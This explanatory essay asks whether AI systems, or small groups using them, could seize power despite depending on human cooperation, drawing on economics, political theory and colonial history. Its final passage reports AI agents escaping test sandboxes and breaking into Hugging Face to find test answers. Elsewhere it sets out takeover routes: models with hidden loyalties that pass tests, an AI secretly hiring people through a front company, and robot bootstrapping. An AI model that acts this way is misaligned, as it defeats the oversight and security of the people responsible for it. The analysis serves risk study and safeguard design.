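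### One country or one company against the rest

Forethought asks whether the leading country in AI could leave all the others behind without fighting anyone. Suppose that once AI can do all work, a larger economy grows at a faster rate, because it can turn more output into more labour. Output then follows

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Let one bloc begin with 60 percent of world output and another with 40, and let *k* be 0.001, so that they start by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After 15 years the first bloc's output is 60 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the second's is 40 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 100, which gives the first bloc 86 percent of the total. Eighteen months later it has 98 percent. The formula then sends its output to infinity, which no real economy could do, so the growth has to level off somewhere.

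The larger bloc wins in this model only if it can do without the smaller one. A country with a quarter of world output, as the United States has now, would lose to the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. Forethought thinks the leader could still pass 50 percent, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Forethought also answers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. A sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but the leader would keep its share of the total and could recover within a few doublings of output. It could also avoid the shock by withdrawing from trade gradually.

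Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build robots abroad. To prevent this, the leader would have to ban a lot of profitable trade. Forethought considers such a ban more likely if a small group had seized the government and was using obedient AI to run it. In that case, the centralised AI actor would start with a national economy rather than a data centre.

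A single company would have much further to go. Forethought supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and has nine months before a rival catches up with its AI. Doubling every month would be enough:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

With yearly doublings, which Forethought considers more realistic just after AGI, it would take almost nine years, and longer if the rest of the world was growing too. In a later note, Forethought says success is more plausible than it first thought, because AI might by then have improved its own software far beyond AGI. The company would also need the government to leave it alone throughout. Hanson remarked in 2008 that if an AI took two years to grow powerful and became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The world would have much more warning of the company's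 growth, because nobody could hide factories worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

### Using the human economy, or starting again

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that a superintelligence could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it was fully self-sufficient. It could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and order from existing DNA laboratories. They add that humans began naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation. This comparison is weak, because early humans could feed themselves and have children without industry, while a computer chip can do neither. The rest of the argument seems right, and it means that dependence on the economy would restrain a patient AI mainly by delaying it. Such an AI would keep the economy healthy and wait to do without it until it could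 replace every input before its reserves ran out.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the delay could be short, because very little hardware would be enough to start again. He imagines that every human dies at once and one AI as clever as von Neumann survives, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, which they use to run more copies of the AI. They also repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and well-kept chips reportedly last for decades. The AI would eventually have to make chips, but Byrnes thinks it could do so with much simpler machines than ASML's. Machines that use electron beams can draw finer patterns than ASML's, which use light. They are far too slow to be profitable, but an AI in no hurry could fill enormous warehouses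 with them.

A critic replied that without people, grids collapse within days and power stations break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI no electricity for any of this. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that his AI would not need a grid. The critic accepted this and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. They still disagreed about how much hardware the first very capable AIs would need. Byrnes assumes about one chip or less for each human-level mind, while the critic expects early systems to need far more. The critic also thinks that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy to make people unnecessary, and that this work would give people time to catch the AI.

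Today's models are closer to the critic's picture. A server with the eight accelerators needed to hold a trillion-parameter model uses roughly 10 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day, night and winter, so the server would need about 140 panels, which would fit on a supermarket roof, plus batteries for the night. Running a million tasks at once would take 200,000 accelerators and about 3.5 million panels. Byrnes's AI could start small, since in his story nobody is left to oppose it. But its robots would have to be able to wire up solar panels, repair each other and eventually build factories without a human technician.

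### What robots could do in 2026

Robots have been strong and precise for a long time. Industrial arms passed human arms in both respects more than half a century ago, as Binder notes, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. By August 2026, robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids still could not do much useful work. Their estimates of production show how few general-purpose robots there were:

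| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | Various, with fast military growth |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

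The type closest to a replacement for human workers is therefore the rarest, and Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating its six-month doubling time from such a small base. They also consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. In that case, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work. An AI would need to replace only enough of them to keep itself supplied, but that would include workers in power stations, mines and chip factories as well as data centres.

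Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human managers are in charge, so a very capable AI might do better. It would still need people at the start. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, about 40,000 workers to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

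## Officials, soldiers and other people who carry out orders

A human ruler needs people to carry out orders, much as an AI with too few robots needs human workers. An order to arrest a judge has no effect unless a clerk draws up the warrant and a police officer goes to the judge's house, and either may refuse. This limit would disappear if a small group could use AI to do the work of officials and soldiers, and it might never apply to an AI acting for itself.

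### Why rulers need cooperation

Around 1552, a French law student, Étienne de la Boétie, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations obey one man who has no power except what they give him. He answered that a tyrant never holds down millions of people by himself. Five or six accomplices support him, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more run the provinces and finances under the six hundred. He thought that guards were mostly for show, and that Roman emperors' guards had killed more emperors than they had saved. His remedy was for people to stop serving the tyrant: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," as the Mises Institute quotes him.

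David Hume made a similar argument in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume argued that the governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which leaves government resting only on opinion. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his soldiers like men, by their opinion. An army of machines would be an exception if its owner could rely on it.

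In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory. He argued that a ruler's authority, labour, skills, money and means of punishment all come from people who cooperate, and he listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, such as strikes and boycotts, that they could use against the ruler. In Emerson's terms, the ruler depends on many people who each control a little of what the ruler needs.

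Withdrawing cooperation is much harder than de la Boétie's advice suggests, because a soldier who refuses alone may be shot. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains military coups as a coordination problem. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters often seize a broadcasting station to make their victory look certain. The opinion that supports a government is therefore partly an opinion about what everyone else will do, and an unpopular ruler can last for decades and then fall in a day. Copies of one AI model would not have to guess what the others would do, because if one copy would obey an order to fire on a crowd, the others probably would too.

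### How rulers lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) explains that dictators face threats from both the people they rule and the elites they rule with. He counted how dictators lost office between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds left by unconstitutional means. Of these 303 leaders, insiders removed 205 (68 percent), popular uprisings removed 11 percent, and another 10 percent stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Insiders therefore removed nearly half of all the dictators he counted. This supports de la Boétie's view of guards and favourites, although insiders who remove a dictator often install another.

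Mass movements also seem to work partly by winning over insiders. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared major campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. They argue that soldiers and civil servants are more willing to change sides when the opposition isn't trying to kill them, and that a government often loses some of its own supporters when it uses violence against unarmed people. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators.

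The record has worsened since then. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts a campaign as successful if it overthrows a government or wins independence within a year of its peak. By that standard, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations, than on the possibility that governments have learned to divide them from within. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

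Critics also dispute the earlier figures. Newspapers and historians are likely to record a failed armed rebellion but may miss a peaceful movement that faded away, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much this could affect the results of the book that Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) based on their article. The book's fullest statistical models used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, and adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, add that the book misreported some results in its own favour. They see no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but say their results are not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in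 April 2026 and defended their position in an August working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

For the question of AI, whether rulers fall when their own people desert them matters more than whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan found that defections by security forces raised a campaign's chance of success by 60 percent, according to E-International Relations' review of their book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Part of that link probably exists because soldiers also desert rulers who are already about to fall. But Svolik's count supports the same conclusion without relying on the disputed comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns.

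If machines replaced the security forces, protesters would have no soldiers or police to win over. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less influence over opponents whose language, religion and culture differ from its own, and drones would have no personal ties to the protesters. Workers could still hurt a ruler by going on strike if the ruler needed them for other things, such as running the power stations.

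### The price of a coalition

Selectorate theory is an attempt to calculate what a ruler has to give people in return for their support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

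Let *R* be the ruler's yearly revenue, *W* the number of people in the coalition and *S* the number in the selectorate. In a simplified two-year version of the theory, a loyal member receives a payment *z* in both years. A rival who wants to take over can offer the whole revenue to his own coalition in the first year, or *R*/*W* each. After that, the rival can choose his supporters afresh, so a member who defects has only a *W*/*S* chance of being among them in the second year. The ruler has to make loyalty at least as attractive as defection:

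2*z* = *R*/*W* + (*W*/*S*)*z*

which gives *z* = (*R*/*W*) ÷ (2 − *W*/*S*). Suppose the revenue is $1,000 million and the selectorate has 10,000 members.

| People the ruler needs | Yearly pay for each | Total cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $0.13 million | $667 million | $333 million |
| 1,000 | $0.53 million | $526 million | $474 million |
| 100 | $5 million | $503 million | $497 million |
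| 10 | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| None | – | Nothing | $1,000 million |

If AI took over the work of 990 of the coalition's 1,000 members, the ruler would save only $26 million a year, because a rival would also need just ten people and could offer each of them $100 million. Replacing the last ten would save $500 million. The last few people whom machines can't replace, perhaps the engineers who can change the AI's instructions, would be in a very strong position. The theory breaks down in the bottom row, where the ruler needs no coalition, because a rival who got control of the same machines wouldn't need one either. The ruler would then have to worry about who can give the AI orders.

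The ordinary public would also lose. Suppose a network of clinics costs $100 million and is worth $50,000 to each person. If the ruler's coalition has 5,000 members, the clinics give them $250 million of benefits, so the ruler can buy support more cheaply with clinics than with cash. With only 100 members, the benefits total $5 million, and the ruler has no reason to build the clinics.

But the transition could be dangerous for the ruler. Coalition members who expect AI to replace them will doubt that they will still be paid next year. If *p* is the chance that the ruler still needs a loyal member in the second year, the left side of the equation becomes *z* + *pz*. With a coalition of 1,000 and *p* at one half, the ruler's total cost rises from $526 million to $714 million. At one-tenth, it reaches the entire $1,000 million, and below that the ruler can't afford the coalition's loyalty.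 These figures assume that the rival promises to keep human staff and that coalition members believe him. A ruler who wanted to replace officers with AI would therefore do better to hide the plan or carry it out very quickly.

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) apply the theory to real changes of government. They estimate the risks of revolution and coup partly from the ruler's health, since a dying ruler can't promise to pay anyone next year. In their account, leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. AI soldiers and officials could reduce both threats, so a ruler who had them would have less need to give way to the public.

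### Coups with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with people who are already powerful, such as heads of state, generals and chief executives of AI companies. Davidson discussed the paper with Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview that begins with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters normally have to recruit some of the armed forces and persuade the rest to stay out of the way, and any officer they approach could report them. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that difficulty.

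One is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament. At present the order passes through generals, colonels and soldiers, and the coup may fail if enough of them refuse. If AI operates the drones, plans the operation and later runs the ministries, and its developers built it to obey whoever is at the top, nobody in that chain will refuse. The army would not have to be fully automated, since according to the paper a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when other forces did not intervene.

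Hidden loyalties in AI systems would let someone with no formal authority over the army do something similar. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve him secretly while it behaves normally in tests. The government might then buy the model for its weapons, police and offices. Because AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI, the model might also pass its loyalty to its successors. Officials would still have the legal right to refuse to cooperate, but they would not know there was anything to refuse until the systems were used against them. At the start, however, the company head would need engineers willing to keep the secret, or an AI able to do the training without them.

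Exclusive access to an advanced AI matters most if one project gets far ahead of the others. A few people inside it could set huge numbers of copies of the AI to work on strategy, hacking, propaganda and weapons design while their opponents had only weaker systems. They would no longer need to win over human experts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. No rival could use the same AI against them, so they would also avoid the problem in the bottom row of the table.

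These routes can support each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best model could use it to put hidden loyalties into the models his company sells, and a president could demand an obedient version of those models for national security. Each stage leaves fewer people who both know what is happening and have the power to stop it.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree in advance on rules for AI systems. Under these rules, AI systems would refuse to help with a coup, and military systems would obey the law even when a superior orders otherwise. To enforce the rules, the paper says developers should secure their models against tampering, record how their staff use them, and let outside experts test them for hidden loyalties. It also recommends giving legislators, courts and independent overseers access to the most capable systems, so that they have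 help as good as the executive's. Control of military AI should be spread among several groups.

Most of these safeguards restore someone or something that can refuse an order. A model that rejects an unlawful order, for example, fills the role of the officer who would have rejected it. But the safeguards would restrain some of the same people who would have to adopt them. A president who controls the courts can also change what counts as lawful. Independent testing seems to be the most useful proposal against hidden loyalties, but the testers would need access to the training process as well as the finished model, because the model might recognise a test.

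One participant in the online discussion of the paper argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have other humans watch over it at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, their coup may hand power to the AI. De la Boétie's tyrants had a similar problem with their guards. A ruler who replaces 1,000 officers with one model depends almost completely on that model and on whoever can alter it.

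Hardware is another obstacle for now, because factories still make far more drones than humanoid robots. Drones can kill people and watch streets, but they can't search a building properly, guard prisoners or keep a water plant working. A coup in the next few years would therefore need many human helpers, though perhaps fewer than before, and the plotters would have to keep paying or frightening them afterwards.

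### People who work for an AI

*Takeover Not Required* (MIRI, 2025), an essay that gives one writer's view, argues that an AI acting for itself might not need to recruit anyone at first, because people may give it authority without being asked. AI safety researchers once debated how strictly developers would isolate their systems. Developers instead trained models on data from across the internet, let them write and run code, and sold them to customers who connected them to whatever tools were available. The most capable system is usually also the most useful, so by the time an AI is capable enough to be dangerous, it is likely to be running many important things already.

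The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns much more, so it takes business from the first. The same pressure to follow an AI without understanding it would apply wherever the AI reliably does better than people and its reasons are hard to follow.

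This argument works well for industries where mistakes do little damage and results come quickly, but it is weaker where one bad decision can ruin a firm. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm did not survive as an independent company. Investors, insurers and regulators all have reasons to demand some supervision. But supervision would help only if the dangerous system made visible mistakes. If an AI did its job well for years, its employers would have little reason to keep paying a team to check it, and people could gradually lose much of their influence before anyone objected.

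Any authority people give an AI would still be limited to a particular job. An AI that trades shares has no authority to buy a warehouse full of chips for itself, so for some purposes it would need helpers who do things their employers have not approved. It could try to persuade them, and researchers have measured how persuasive models are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes online debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 had some basic facts about its opponent,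 it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner.

The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they may well be more persuasive. But both experiments measured stated opinions, so they are open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that participants in such tests give up very little. Shifting millions of people's opinions slightly could decide an election, but getting one technician to copy a secret file is a different task, and neither experiment provides much evidence about it.

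Even a very persuasive AI would take a risk by asking openly for help. Suppose it tells 10,000 people what it is and persuades one in 1,000 to help. It gets ten helpers, but if only one in 100 of the others reports it, the authorities receive about 100 reports. An ordinary job advertisement carries almost none of this risk. The AI could act through a company whose human director believes he works for an investor who avoids publicity. The director could hire a manager, who hires drivers and electricians, and none of them would need to know that they were working for an AI.

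De la Boétie and Sharp both assumed that people know whom they are obeying. A driver can't withdraw his cooperation from an AI he has never heard of, so the AI's dependence on him gives him no real power over it. But people who think they are doing an ordinary job will do only what ordinary employees do. They will go home at five, answer questions from the police, and leave if their wages are late. The AI could get a building wired without revealing its purpose, but it could hardly ask the electricians to defend the building against soldiers without telling them why.

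Helpers who did know the truth would have a further reason for caution, because an AI working towards self-sufficiency would need them less each year (the low *p* case in the coalition example). They should ask for their money early and think about changing sides. De la Boétie gave the favourites of tyrants a similar warning with a fable in which a fox declines to visit a sick lion because many tracks lead into the den and none lead out. He wrote that most favourites approached the tyrant anyway because they could see his treasure.

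## Ruling at a distance: empires and trading companies

The tyrants de la Boétie wrote about lived among their favourites, but a government with an overseas empire had to rely on officials and soldiers who were months' travel away. By the time it heard what they had done, it was usually too late to stop them. Distance limited what past rulers could know and control more than it limited what their agents could conquer.

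### Strength and distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding offered a simple model in which the military strength a country can use at any place falls as that place gets further from home. He called the rate of this fall the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram, which reduces the world to a line with one country at point A and another at point B.

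Suppose A has a strength of 100 at home and B has 40. Each loses 2 for every 100 kilometres, and they are 2,000 kilometres apart. At B's home, A still has

100 − (2 × 20) = 60

and prevails over B's 40. If travel were harder and both lost 4 for every 100 kilometres, A would arrive with only 20, and B would be safe. The two would be equally strong, at 30 each, at a point 250 kilometres from B's home, and a border might settle there. Political scientists have used the model to predict where fighting happens. They expect battles where the two strengths are about equal, and expect a defender that is weaker even at home to give in without one.

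A country can reduce the loss by keeping troops and supplies near where it expects to fight. Boulding thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to build more long-range missiles. He also thought aircraft and missiles were making distance matter less, which other strategists dispute. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers misjudge the relative power of two countries if they leave out the gradient.

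Distance now barely slows information. Until the nineteenth century, most long messages travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. After a telegraph cable linked Britain to Bombay in 1870, London could send an order in hours, but a regiment still took weeks to arrive. Computer networks have cut those hours to a fraction of a second, but soldiers, robots, fuel and transformers still need transport. A network helps its user apply force far away only if someone or something there can already do the work, such as a guard who accepts payment or a drone that accepts remote commands.

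### Travel time and the size of states

Travel time also affects how large a state can be. Suppose a ruler can hold only the land that his troops can reach within *T* days, moving *v* kilometres a day in any direction. The most he can hold is

area = π(*vT*)²

An army that covers 20 kilometres a day can reach about 500,000 square kilometres within 20 days, roughly the area of Spain. Riders who cover 100 kilometres a day can bring news from an area 25 times as large in the same time. A ruler who relied on both would hear promptly about many revolts that his army could not reach before they spread.

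Distance could also weaken the people who were supposed to restrain a ruler. In *When Distance Mattered* (2010), the political scientist David Stasavage found that medieval and early modern European states could sustain an active representative assembly much more easily if they were geographically compact. Travel was expensive, so members from distant provinces could not keep coming to the capital to check how the king spent their taxes.

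In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries with a different trade-off. A large country can spread the cost of an army and an administration over more taxpayers, but its people tend to disagree more about what the government should do. Faster messages would not remove that disagreement, so an AI that could contact every district in the world instantly might still find many of them hard to govern.

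### The East India Company

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the 1850s it governed roughly 120 million people in India from an office in the City of London. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, counts about 150 regular office staff in 1784 and nearly 300 in 1833, besides more than 4,000 men in the warehouses. The staff worked under 24 directors elected by the shareholders. Popular accounts often mention how small the office was, but the figure of 35 permanent employees in Open Magazine's *The First Predator* is for about 1700, long before the conquest.

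A ship took about five months to sail round Africa to India, and London's procedures were nearly as slow as the ships. According to Philips, clerks rarely needed less than six months to collect the documents and draft a reply to a letter from India. The Board of Control, which supervised the Company for the British government, usually kept the draft for another three or four. An official in Calcutta who asked a question could therefore expect an answer after at least

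5 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 19 months

of which nine had nothing to do with distance. By 1807 the office was two years behind with its letters. The Company's chairmen admitted in 1829 that, except on general policy and personal cases, instructions rarely reached India while there was still time to act on them. They thought London's judgments were still useful, because officials could follow them next time.

Distance severely limited the East India Company's directors, but it did not stop the Company from growing. For at least 30 years after its first great victory, at Plassey in 1757, mainstream opinion in British politics condemned conquest as bad for a trading company, but the Company's men in India kept conquering. Robert Clive won at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against some 50,000, after secretly arranging for the opposing commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted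 the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, gives more weight to money than to weapons in explaining how foreign merchants beat powerful Indian kings. He doubts that better weapons were the answer, because the kings also hired European officers and bought cannon. The Company had richer land to tax in Bengal, which was far more productive than the dry interior where its main rivals lived, and it taxed that land more effectively. It kept the Indian landlords who collected taxes from the peasants and gave them property rights they could sell, but it auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay. Its revenue rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853, while most rival states lost revenue as they fought.

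The Company also borrowed from Indian bankers. It raised 90 percent of its war finance in India, although loans cost about half as much in England. Open Magazine's review of a later book by Roy quotes his view that the Company came to rule "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". Merchants who had lived through raids and regional wars often preferred the Company to their local rulers. This explains the support of merchants better than that of peasants, who were not consulted.

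Very few of the people who worked for the Company's government were British. Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* puts the number of Britons in India in 1805 at 31,000, of whom 22,000 worked for the army and 2,000 for the civil government. The Company's army grew from the 3,000 at Plassey to about 153,000 in 1808. In 1845, about 94 percent of its soldiers were Indian (235,684, alongside 13,715 Europeans), according to a gazetteer reproduced on the Victorian Web. The British Crown had about 28,000 troops of its own there as well. The Company kept its soldiers' loyalty partly by being a reliable employer. In Madras it paid pensions after 22 years of service, whereas Haidar Ali, the ruler of Mysore, once cut his cavalry's paid days and expected them to make up the difference by plunder.

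In 1857 most of the Indian troops in the Company's Bengal army mutinied. David (2001) argues in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* that they mutinied mainly over conditions of service, including poor career prospects and worsening relations with their officers. Many other historians put religion or wider social grievances first. Either way, Britain nearly lost northern India because the people it had armed stopped obeying. It won the war with British reinforcements, loyal Indian troops and allied princes, and then relied less on Indian soldiers. In 1845 India had between five and six Indian soldiers for each European one, counting the Crown's regiments. The ratio set for the Bengal army in 1859 was two to one, according to Hansard (1930).

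### How Parliament took over

The Company's weakest point was in London. In 1773 it needed a government loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to give Bengal a governor-general and a council that could outvote him. The India Act of 1784 created the Board of Control, which could rewrite the directors' letters to India and, as a last resort, get a court order forcing them to send the new version. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped its trading in 1833. In 1858, after the mutiny, the Crown took over its territories and its army.

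Parliament could have abolished the Company much sooner, but many members had reasons not to. Philips found that 45 of the 110 men who served as directors between 1784 and 1833 were also members of Parliament, and that 60 to 100 members usually owned Company shares. Each director could also give away jobs that he could have sold for £5,000 to £6,000 a year. A bill to hand the Company to seven commissioners failed in 1783, partly because opponents feared that ministers would get to hand out all those jobs. The Company had the time and money to influence Parliament, and members of Parliament did not trust each other with the Company's power.

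### Mexico and Peru

Spanish adventurers conquered two American empires much faster than the Company conquered India. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo treated their success as a precedent for an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and in 1521 captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, seized the emperor at their first meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

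In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with a tiny share of the world's resources and little initial knowledge of it. The force's technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. Kokotajlo explains that he was answering people with an overly simple model of military takeovers, who assumed that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

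Kokotajlo is not a historian and took his numbers from Wikipedia, but historians support the smallest ones. James Lockhart traced the lives of Pizarro's 168 companions in *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972). Cortés reported about 900 Spaniards before the final siege of Tenochtitlan, close to the essay's figure of 1,000. The essay's range of 80,000 to 200,000 local allies is much less certain. Nobody made a reliable count, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish writers shaped their accounts to present the conquest as a just war. Even with 80,000 allies, the Spaniards were a little over 1 percent of the army that took the city.

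The essay wrongly says Albuquerque had completed his plan to take the key ports by 1513. His attack on Aden failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Without Aden, Portugal could not close the Red Sea to its rivals.

The main objection to the essay was about disease. Matthew Barnett replied that smallpox and other European infections had already wrecked American societies, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African states had no better weapons than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo answered that no plague had helped Albuquerque, and that a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one if disease removed 90 percent of its opponents' strength. His critics objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may be unable to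 organise an army at all.

The timing of the epidemics supports one side in Mexico and the other in Peru. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and taken its emperor hostage, and most of the population decline came over the following century. But the epidemic did kill the next emperor and many defenders before the siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption" and dropped that limit after reading three histories, but it seems worth keeping, at least for Peru.

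Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo says he didn't pick only the successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But other Spanish expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Cortés lost much of his force when he fled Tenochtitlan by night in 1520, and he might easily have died.

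Local allies matter most for the question of dependence. Tlaxcala, a city that hated Aztec rule, sheltered Cortés after his flight and supplied much of his army. Its leaders were using the Spaniards against an old enemy and could not have known that Spain would later break its promises to its allies. One critic of the essay pointed out that the Aztec and Inca empires were both fairly new and very unpopular, and that the Spaniards controlled much less afterwards than the word "conquest" suggests. In Peru, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Spain did not finish the conquest until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

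### From local allies to machines

Boulding's gradient describes only the strength that a country sends from home. The conquerors found most of theirs on the spot:

strength at a place = what arrives from home + what the conqueror can recruit there

Cortés took Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 men of his own and tens of thousands of local allies. An AI could likewise be weak by itself almost everywhere but strong wherever people, companies or machines worked for it. Its dependence on others at the start is therefore a poor reason to think it could never take over.

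But the conquerors had to change how they ruled to get local help. The Company had to pay its soldiers on time, protect the property of landlords who paid their taxes, and leave many Indian princes on their thrones. It still depended on Indian soldiers a century after Plassey, and their mutiny ended its rule. An AI that relied on human helpers for that long would have to make similar bargains and would face similar risks.

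In some ways an AI would be worse off than Cortés. His men could eat local maize and his allies already had weapons, but an AI can run only where somebody has installed suitable chips and a power supply. The Aztecs also had little means of learning what Spaniards had done in the Caribbean, and Atahualpa, the emperor Pizarro captured, seems to have known nothing of Cortés. Today news of an attempted takeover in one country could reach every other government within minutes. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards owed much of their cunning to experience of earlier conquests, while an AI would have read about many conquests and carried out none. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but the Spanish cases can't be used to test that, since nobody involved was much more intelligent than the rest.

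In other ways, an AI would have advantages that no empire had. Robert Clive got rich in Bengal while the East India Company's directors waited for letters. Distant copies of one AI would probably share its aims much more closely than Clive shared the directors' aims, and they could report back at once. The Company also had no substitute for its Indian soldiers, whereas an AI with enough capable robots could replace its human helpers before they had any reason to mutiny.

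Parliament could also change the Company's powers without sending soldiers to India, because the Company's directors, shareholders and charter were in London. A small group that used an AI to seize power abroad would be vulnerable in the same way if its members and their company were still subject to a government at home. An AI acting for itself, with copies running in many countries, might have no head office for anyone to take over.

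## Noticing a problem and ordering a shutdown

News of what the East India Company's agents in India had done usually took about five months to reach its directors. A company that runs an AI can get an alert within minutes, but someone with the authority to stop the system still has to understand the alert and decide to act. Two incidents at OpenAI and a government order to Anthropic, all in 2026, give some idea of how long this takes.

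### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model from affecting the outside world. Agents using two of the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

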